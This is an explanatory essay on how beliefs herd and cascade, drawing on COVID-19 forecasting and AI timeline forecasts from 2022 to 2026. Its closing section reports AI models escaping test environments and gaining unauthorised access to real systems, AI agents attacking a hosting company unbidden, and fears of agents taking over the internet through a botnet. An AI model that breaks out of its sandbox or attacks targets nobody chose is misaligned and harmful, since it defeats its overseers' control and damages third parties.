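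*Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* followed people over a longer period, from March to August 2020, and found that they did feel more at risk when the virus was more common than usual where they lived.

Beliefs about how deadly the virus was did not rise as cases and deaths climbed. In the March survey, respondents on average put their chance of dying if infected at 14%, about ten times common estimates at the time. A minority of very high answers accounted for much of the excess, and the median was only 3.8%. People who got information from Fox News put their chance of infection at 17%, compared with 23% for those who used CNN, but the two groups gave almost identical estimates of their chance of dying if infected.

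### Governments that followed their neighbours

Within two weeks in March 2020, about 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, closed schools and workplaces, cancelled public events and restricted movement within the country. These countries differed widely in the age of their populations, hospital capacity and how far the virus had spread, so Sebhatu and colleagues asked why they had acted at nearly the same time.

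The study followed 36 countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020. For each measure, it estimated how the daily adoption rate among countries that had not yet acted depended on conditions at home and on how many others in the same region had already acted. Each earlier adopter in the region raised the rate by 32% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%). If these effects multiply, as the model assumes, a country with three earlier adopters in its region would adopt at about 2.3 times the rate of an otherwise identical country with none.

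Conditions within a country affected how quickly it acted less than one might expect. Countries with more hospital beds acted more slowly and densely populated ones acted faster, but a country's own death rate was a poor predictor of its speed. More democratic countries acted more slowly but responded more strongly to what their neighbours did.

*Follow my leader*, a plain-language account of the study by Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, describes two motives for copying other governments. A government may suspect that its neighbours know something it does not, the reasoning that starts an information cascade. It may also fear that critics will call it a laggard if people die, whatever it privately thinks of the measure. Closing schools nationwide is close to a yes-or-no decision, so, like a signature on an open letter, it reveals little about the evidence behind it.

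The reflection problem still applies, because neighbouring countries also share travellers, news and outbreaks. The researchers checked whether the WHO's announcement of 11 March could explain the pattern, and the main results did not change. But their main model controls for deaths in each country, not for deaths in neighbouring countries. A French official who watched Italian hospitals fill up had good reason to act before many people died in France, and would have had the same reason if Italy had not locked down. The 32% therefore probably combines learning from neighbours' epidemics with copying their policies, and the study cannot show how much was copying.

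Sebhatu and colleagues warn that countries that copied others may have locked down too early or too late for their circumstances. The researchers do not estimate the best lockdown date for any country, so their results do not show that copying led to worse decisions.

### Masks in spring 2020

On 29 February the US surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that people wear cloth face coverings in shops and other crowded places. The WHO changed its advice to the public on masks on 5 June.

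New evidence appeared between the two American statements. In late March, the CDC reported on a nursing home near Seattle where more than half of the residents who tested positive had no symptoms at the time. If people could pass on the virus before they felt ill, advising only the sick to wear masks would leave much of its spread unaddressed. The CDC gave this as its reason for the change.

That evidence was about how the virus spread, though, not whether masks stopped it. The first randomised trial of masks against COVID-19 was not published until November 2020, and its result was inconclusive. The February message had also combined a claim about effectiveness with a plea to save supplies. The two were hard to reconcile, since health workers needed masks because masks gave some protection. Recommending cloth coverings let officials encourage the public to cover their faces without competing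 with hospitals for medical masks. So the change had at least two causes, and officials could have admitted the uncertainty about masks earlier without any new study.

The February "consensus" on masks was also regional. Masks were already common in much of East Asia, and in late March the head of China's disease control agency said people in Europe and the United States were making a big mistake by not wearing them. A reader who counted the American agencies and the WHO as several independent judgments would have missed a large group of specialists who disagreed.

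### A laboratory origin in spring 2021

In February 2020, a statement by 27 scientists in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. A month later, five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they found no laboratory-based scenario plausible. President Trump then promoted the laboratory theory, which made it harder for his opponents to take it seriously. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that said people had made the virus.

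Opinion on the origin of COVID-19 seemed to reverse within a few weeks in spring 2021. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained viable and that investigators should take both seriously. On 23 May *The Wall Street Journal* reported that three researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sought hospital care in November 2019. Three days later President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to report on the question within 90 days, and Facebook stopped removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made.

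Little of this was new evidence about where the virus came from. The hospital visits might have been for ordinary illnesses, and the failure to find an infected animal was only weakly informative. But people faced less of a penalty for discussing the theory, because Trump had left office and well-known scientists had publicly raised the question. The shift therefore seems to have happened mostly because the kind of social pressure that sustains an availability cascade had ended.

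The earlier consensus was also weaker than it looked because some people who repeated the *Lancet* statement's conclusion were relying on a source with a stake in the answer. Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, ran a nonprofit that had passed American research money to the Wuhan institute, and readers did not learn this from the statement.

In 2021 it became respectable to treat a laboratory accident as a possible origin of the pandemic, but most specialists did not come to think it the likelier explanation. When the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, later surveyed 168 experts, they gave a research-related accident about a one-in-five chance on average. The origin remains disputed. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought that specialists were nearly certain in 2020 that no accident had happened and completely reversed their view in 2021, which exaggerates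 both their early certainty and the later change.

### How well people forecast the toll

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 2,086 members of the British public and 140 experts recruited through social media, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians. Between 7 and 12 April 2020, when Britain was already in lockdown, the researchers asked almost all of these participants to predict the pandemic's effects by the end of the year. Everyone also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

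| Question about the UK by 31 December 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from COVID-19 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| People infected | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 people infected | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |

The experts did better than the public on every question but were still overconfident. Only 36% of their ranges for deaths contained the actual number, compared with 10% of the public's. The experts' forecasts for deaths were fairly similar, with about half between 15,000 and 45,000. Most were wrong in the same direction, so averaging more of them would not have helped. One likely reason for the error is that the toll depended on political decisions still to come, such as when to lift the lockdown.

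The public greatly underestimated the number of infections and greatly overestimated deaths per infection, and these errors partly cancelled out. Someone who took the official figures literally, without knowing what they left out, would have made both errors. Britain was testing mainly hospital patients, so the count missed most infections, and the people it did include were unusually ill.

Forecasts improved when forecasters could soon see the results. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed specialists in modelling infectious disease every week from mid-February to mid-May 2020, with about 19 taking part each time. Every Monday and Tuesday, they predicted the number of US cases by the end of that week. In the first four surveys, their combined median was on average 51% below the actual number. In the next nine,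 it was on average 2.5% away from the actual number, though errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

The same specialists did worse on the year's death toll, which they could not check until December. Between mid-March and early May, their combined median forecast ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000 deaths, and the actual number was 336,802. Their uncertainty ranges were much better, since the 90% ranges in the first four of these surveys and the 80% range in the fifth all contained the actual number. On 16 March they gave a 45% chance to more than 250,000 deaths, so an official who looked only at the median would have missed how seriously they took a much worse outcome.

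Even with more data, formal models did not outperform people at everything. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two comparisons of short-term COVID-19 forecasts, one from Germany and Poland and one from Britain. In both, groups of people predicted cases better than the models did, while combined models predicted deaths better.

### What carries over to AI

The television studies are good evidence that a trusted commentator can change what people do about a danger they cannot judge for themselves, even when their own health is at stake. The same could easily happen with AI risk, which people have less reason to check because being wrong about it is unlikely to harm them personally, whereas a Hannity viewer who underestimated the virus might catch it. The effect may differ in size, though, because Fox's evening viewers had a median age of 68 and few other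 sources of news, and they could respond with simple actions such as washing their hands.

Governments also seem likely to copy each other's AI rules when officials don't know how well those rules will work. During the pandemic, governments could watch infections rise or fall in neighbouring countries within weeks of a decision, an advantage that AI policy mostly lacks. Sweden, for example, kept many schools and workplaces open, and others could compare its death rate with those of its neighbours. A country that adopts an unusual rule against catastrophic AI risk may wait decades for evidence that it was right.

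The biggest difference between the pandemic and AI risk is that people could check their beliefs about the pandemic against events as it unfolded. Suppose that in March 2020 one person thought infections doubled every three days and another thought every six. After 12 days, the first would expect 16 times as many infections as at the start and the second four times as many, so people could soon tell from even imperfect counts which estimate was closer.

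Suppose one person thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another thinks 10%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance under the first view and a 90% chance under the second, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Five such years in a row have a 95% chance under the first view and a 59% chance under the second, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. After those five years, an observer who initially found the two views equally plausible would still give the 10% view a 38% chance of being right. If the danger begins only when AI reaches some future level of ability, the quiet years before then are no evidence against it.

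Some beliefs about AI get regular feedback. METR's measurements of the tasks that AI can complete are roughly equivalent to COVID case counts, and a forecast of next year's AI test scores can be checked next year. People can also track cyberattacks and job losses over time, although they will argue about which ones AI caused. This evidence can correct AI timelines and estimates of smaller harms, but it is much less informative about how likely a powerful system is to cause a catastrophe.

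In surveys from March 2020, Americans' estimates of their chance of infection rose with the national case count, but their estimates of how deadly the virus was did not. Someone who follows AI test results may likewise get better at predicting what AI will be able to do without getting better at judging how dangerous it is.

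## How forecasts of AI progress moved together, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, 91 users of two web forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum (which serves the effective altruism movement), answered a survey that asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Those who relied mainly on their independent impression could name themselves.

The two most common answers, "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each came up at least twice as often as any other. Cotra had published a long report on AI timelines in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else. The results changed little when the organisers gave more points for a first choice than for a third.

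The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who named all three had consulted fewer than three independent opinions.

Anyone could take part, so the respondents may not resemble other forum users, let alone AI researchers. The survey recorded ranks, not weights, so someone who copied Cotra's date exactly would have given the same answer as someone who gave it slightly more weight than anyone else's. Respondents probably chose "Myself" too often, since people like to think of their views as their own. One respondent wrote afterwards that they might have been too eager to claim a view of their own, when many of their views were intuitions picked up from the people around them. They thought even their considered opinions owed a lot to Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

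A forum post from the same month proposed that people who report a timeline should also say whom they defer to, so that listeners can count a shared source only once.

### The sources that forecasters share

Forecasters in 2026 can draw on much more information than Cotra's report, but a lot of it comes from a few organisations. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, combines them into a community estimate and has two questions about AGI. The easier milestone is a single system that can, among other things, solve the maths part of a college entrance test from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one is the announcement of the first "general AI system".

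In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project's members, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, maintain a mathematical model of AI progress and publish new forecast dates every few months. METR times human experts on software tasks and finds the longest tasks, by human time, that an AI model can complete with 50% or 80% success. Forecasters call this length the model's time horizon. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel of experts and superforecasters every month.

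These sources also rely on one another. The first version of the AI Futures Project's model used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would replace software engineers, and the current version displays its results on Epoch's index. METR bases its public case that Anthropic has sped up largely on a version of Epoch's index for Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict METR's time horizons. A careful reader checking whether these sources agree would encounter METR's measurements several times.

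### Earlier, later, earlier again

In the first and largest recorded swing, Metaculus users brought their date for the easier milestone forward by almost 17 years in about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*. A copy of the Metaculus page saved in February 2026 by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, shows a later date for the harder milestone. The table lists these with other forecasts. Dates for different milestones are not comparable, so only rows with the same forecasters and the same milestone can show a shift.

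| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | 2050 |
| About 2022 | Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | October 2042 |
| 2023 | Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | January 2026 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | AI replaces a company's software engineers | Late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus users | Harder AGI question | April 2033 |
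| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI replaces a company's software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters on the same panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI replaces a company's researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI replaces a company's researchers | During 2027 |

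New arrivals explain part of the Metaculus swing. In the spring of 2022, a forum user noticed that about 60 people had joined one of the AGI questions within a few days, increasing the number of forecasters by about 20%, as the predicted date was moving earlier. The user suspected that new AI papers, alarm on LessWrong and a mention on a popular blog had sent them there, in which case they were not a random sample of forecasters.

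The LessWrong post follows the same named individuals over time, so new arrivals cannot explain the revisions it records. In 2023 and 2024 most of the people it tracks moved their AGI dates earlier. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. In early 2026 all the forecasts moved earlier, including the post author's own.

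The post discloses that some forecasters changed their definition of AGI between forecasts, that many of the uncertainty ranges are the author's estimates, and that all forecasts are rounded to four dates, so one from August 2025 appears under "late 2025". The rounding makes the chart readable but obscures the order in which forecasters moved, which is the first thing to check if someone suspects copying.

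### The evidence forecasters cited

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two weeks later, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reviewed the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). At the start of the year, he had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress, in which AI would by August have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person eight hours. AI had not reached that level, and there had been no very large jump even though several companies had trained models much bigger than GPT-4.

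AI was still improving faster than before. Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. Many forecasters nevertheless moved their dates later that year, partly because they had expected progress to speed up even more. Forecasters who respond to evidence revise their forecasts according to the gap between what they expected and what happened, and in 2025 that gap was the same for many well-informed people.

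In April 2026 the AI Futures Project published the changes behind its shorter timelines in enough detail for readers to check them. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the time horizon that he thought AI would need before it could replace software engineers, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each change matters. If the horizon is now h and the milestone requires H, the wait is

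doubling time × log₂(H / h)

In April 2026 the horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, Kokotajlo's old assumptions give 12 doublings of 5.5 months each, or about 66 months. His new ones give 10.4 doublings of 4 months, or about 42 months. Changing only the doubling time would have saved 18 months, and changing only the requirement would have saved 9. (The project's full model lets progress accelerate, so its dates are earlier, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half.)

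Most of the two-year difference therefore came from a trend that anyone could look up, and the rest from one person's impression of one model. Two strangers who had read METR's results and done this calculation would have changed their forecasts in the same way. But some of the change came from the measurement and not from AI itself, because the project had switched to a new version of METR's test, which showed a faster trend. If METR's method has a flaw, every forecast that uses this formula has the same error.

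Company revenue is a more independent check because it depends on what customers pay, not on METR's tasks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Most of the acceleration reflects the growing share of Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. A forecaster could have become more bullish in early 2026 from revenue alone.

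Other forecasters gave reasons based on their own use of the tools. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one researcher expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the researcher expected AI to complete only tasks that would take a person hours or days. This forecast is narrower than "AGI is coming sooner", so it is easier to check against later events.

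### Signs of copying

The same forecasters also say when they have borrowed from one another. In August 2025, Kokotajlo credited a conversation with Greenblatt when explaining a change in his timeline. In the summer of 2026, he was estimating how quickly the extra speed that software engineers gain from AI was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo is a bullish forecaster, but he used a more cautious five months, partly because Greenblatt and Lifland, whose judgment he respects, thought the growth was slower.

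Kokotajlo was also struck that three methods (staff speed-ups, revenue and METR's time horizons) had given him nearly the same date "independently". They are less independent than that suggests, because he chose the assumptions for all three and all three feed into one model. The project's members tried not to look at the results while choosing their assumptions, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Such bias would have the same effect as counting one source several times, with the forecaster's own prior opinion as the source.

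People also use well-known forecasts as reference points for their own. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, one reader first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the two forecasters' numbers, they decided they were close to Lifland on most points, and said their own views weren't very stable. Someone who starts by asking which of two forecasters they are closer to has already ruled out most other answers. Not everyone works this way. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a forum post in favour of wide ranges of dates, one participant gave even odds of fully automated AI research within five years, and said that deferring to other experts did not lengthen this by much.

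### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic is the best recent case for separating copying from evidence, because so many people responded to it in writing within three weeks. A small team worked on it for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stressed the uncertainty of the report's estimate that the pace had doubled. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

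Lifland and colleagues concluded from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Their revision was large because the news greatly surprised them, as it should be if they were responding to evidence. They also tried several simpler methods. Most gave 2027 as the date when AI would be able to replace a company's researchers, and one gave mid-2028. Several of these methods start from data about Anthropic, including a graph the company had published of how much of its research AI now does, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if each had used a different company's data.

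The people explaining the report to everyone else were much the same as in 2022. Cotra had joined METR by then, though she had not worked on the report or seen the redacted parts. The day after it came out, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year. She thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Christiano gave three days of talks and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, predicted that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Someone who consulted Cotra, Christiano and Kokotajlo that month would have heard three of the top five people on the 2022 list discuss the same report.

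Karthik Tadepalli also accepted the report's implications at first and later took some of that back. He had published an explanation that largely agreed with METR. In a poll on Anthropic's internal chat, staff had reported working up to 12 times faster with the latest model. Tadepalli and Cotra both used the poll to show that AI's help could account for the whole acceleration, though METR itself had treated it as very loose evidence. Tadepalli put a sevenfold speed-up into a model Greenblatt had built and got an overall acceleration of about 1.6 times.

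On 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) calculated in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of the computing power it uses for experiments, than lose its AI models. He doubted that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12 times. This figure is probably too low for this comparison because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving, and Tadepalli expects the truth to be somewhat higher.

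He also objected that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If that had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He added that Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals' public models that autumn, which is surprising if a lead in automated research decides who is ahead. And evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not show that it will soon outdo experts in every other field, where useful data may be harder to collect. These objections do not refute METR's estimate that the pace had doubled, but they weaken the argument from that estimate to superintelligence in 2027.

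Tadepalli's retreat is a small piece of evidence against a pure cascade. He could publicly go back on his first reaction because METR, Cotra and Lifland's team had published their numbers and reasoning, so he could find the weak step. Forecasts also still differed. Mowshowitz put the chance of AI able to replace researchers in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, after hearing the same arguments, expected superintelligence by 2030.

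### Why forecasts should not drift

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't expect to move in a particular direction. Suppose Priya gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and is waiting for a test result. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the result will be strong, which would raise her figure to 60%. A weak result must then lower it to 20%, because

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

If a forecaster expects to be at 50% next month whatever happens, she already has reason to say 50% today. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next month, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

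The rule allows large moves, including moves that everybody makes together. A strong result raises the estimate of everyone who sees it. A forecaster can also move a long way on news she gave only a 4% chance. If that news would take Priya from 30% to 80%, its absence should lower her estimate only to about 28%. Her record would probably show years of small, unnoticed decreases and perhaps one jump.

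The rule also does not apply to median dates, which are what most forecasters publish. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. Their median is about 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the date is now a year later even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Some of the shift to later dates in 2025 may have happened this way. A proper test uses the probability of a specific event by a fixed date, such as AGI by 2030, and checks whether earlier revisions could have predicted later ones.

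The record is too thin for that test, but it allows a few weaker checks. The changes of direction between 2024 and 2026 count against a steady drift. The unanimity of early 2026 is weak evidence either way. If all ten people were responding to the same new models, their revisions are closer to one observation than to ten. If each had instead moved independently in a random direction, there would have been only a 1 in 512 chance of all ten moving the same way.

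Errors that all run in the same direction are more worrying. Todd counts himself among the people whose forecasts were too slow. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. By October 2026, his projections of AI capabilities from existing trends had turned out too low. He says that someone who took company leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowed 6 to 18 months for them would have done pretty well. If nearly everyone had been discounting the companies' predictions too heavily, they could have corrected for it in advance. However, these forecasts covered only one 18-month period, and a single unexpected burst of progress would make everyone look too slow at once.

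Mowshowitz similarly complained that people who made major revisions in November 2026 should have made many of them months earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt still expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But companies gain from appearing to be ahead, so an outsider could reasonably discount what Anthropic wrote about itself and revise once METR had looked inside the company. An outsider who expected METR to confirm Anthropic's account, but waited for that confirmation before revising at all, would violate Bayes' rule.

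Tadepalli suspected a different fault, "suspiciously asymmetric" updating. When METR's report came out, people posted that they felt physically ill. He considered Google's return to the front evidence in the other direction, and a forecaster who updates sharply on alarming news should update at least somewhat on news like that. Researchers could check for this by asking forecasters to write down in advance how much each possible result would change their forecasts.

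The same rule applies to the LessWrong comparison. Its author saw that everyone's forecasts had recently moved earlier, felt able to predict their own next change from this, and took that as a reason to move now. This is sound if the other forecasters know something the author doesn't. It counts the evidence twice if they were all reacting to new models and METR results that the author had already taken into account. The chart doesn't show which case applies, because it gives people's dates without their reasons.

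### Forecasters who stayed apart

Months of paid, structured argument hardly narrowed the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, which suggests that people do not easily copy one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October to test whether argument could bring together forecasts of the largest risks to humanity. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, read the other side's reasons, and could win prizes for persuading others. At the end, the median AI specialist still gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

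That result predates ChatGPT and concerned an outcome that nobody could check. But it shows that people who see another group's conclusions don't always copy them, at least when they have a reputation for their own judgment. It is weaker evidence about copying within each group, where people may share sources and habits of thought.

The surveys of AI researchers also provide evidence against herding. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, a change of wording moved the forecast date by 69 years. If most researchers had borrowed a date from a famous forecaster, they would have given a similar date whatever the wording. The gap suggests that many worked out an answer on the spot, with little thought or copying. Their median answers about risk changed less with the wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey method, the organisers randomly assigned one of three wordings of the question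 about extinction or similar outcomes, and the median was 5% or 10% for each. Individual answers were very spread out, so researchers had not settled on a shared number for the risk either.

People who agree about the data can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a survey of predictions for that year, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. It contrasts Lifland, who at one point had a median of around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether high benchmark scores mean that AI can do real jobs, so another year of scores that both camps predicted equally well would not settle it.

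In the most recent large test, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in April and May 2026, most people hardly changed their ratings. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had rated AI's social impact nine months before, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point.

The panel's AGI dates were far later than those of the AI Futures Project. The panel defined AGI as an AI system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and, if so, a median date of 2050. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance by 2050 at 40%, and would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.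 In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, and better than top experts at nearly every task, would arrive before 2028.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts show that its members were not simply extending METR's trend, which they had seen in the survey. The institute asked when AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes 2.4 doublings. If the horizon kept doubling every 210 days, METR's long-run rate at 50% success, AI would reach eight hours in about September 2027. At the 2025 rate, it would do so in about March 2027. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Even if the experts' date means January 2030, they expected each doubling to take about 18 months, which is slower than at any time in the record.

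Forecasters who are slow to copy others can also be slow to accept evidence. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours in a new model before the survey had closed. The panel answered six months before METR published its report on Anthropic. If the institute asks the same people the AGI question again, the change in their answers will show how much that report moved forecasters outside the small group that wrote and explained it.

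## The warnings of September 2026

Two months before METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasters' views, a researcher who had just left the company warned a much larger audience about human extinction. Within a week, several of his colleagues had publicly agreed with him, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress, and *TIME* had made the subject its cover story. Most of these people gave their reasons in writing, so it is fairly easy to see who spoke after whom and what each added.

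### What people knew by the end of August

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their AI models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

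The public learned about this in stages. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and OpenAI's first, incomplete public account to the end of July. (So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book of the same title with Yudkowsky.) In late August METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and according to Yudkowsky et al., outsiders learned only then that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

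People inside the companies had already called for ways to slow AI development. In June, Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause, according to Dispatches in *AI and Its Discontents*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

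### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, aged 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped them but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would be careful.

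He also wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World in *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). If anything, he added, executives soften their language for the press.

The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can account for several, so the number of people was smaller. The posts still reached a much larger audience than any earlier resignation from an AI company.

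Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He must have replied within about eight hours, because *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his reply on the morning of 9 September, European time.

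Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Joe Benton, a third safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Choe reported in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM* that Benton resigned too on 11 September, writing that safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in a race.

Politicians reacted faster than they had to any earlier warning of this kind. *Fortune* reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. He had been working on the bill before Coxon resigned.

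### Amodei's essay

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies must improve AI models more slowly. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and some sacrificed themselves for the group.

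The incident had done little damage, but Amodei worried that a group with the same disposition and greater abilities could do far more. He thought that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

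Amodei also said he had thought the 2023 call for a pause "made little sense" because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought researchers could learn a great deal from the latest models about how AI goes wrong, so an extra year or two would be valuable. He did not endorse Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving models.

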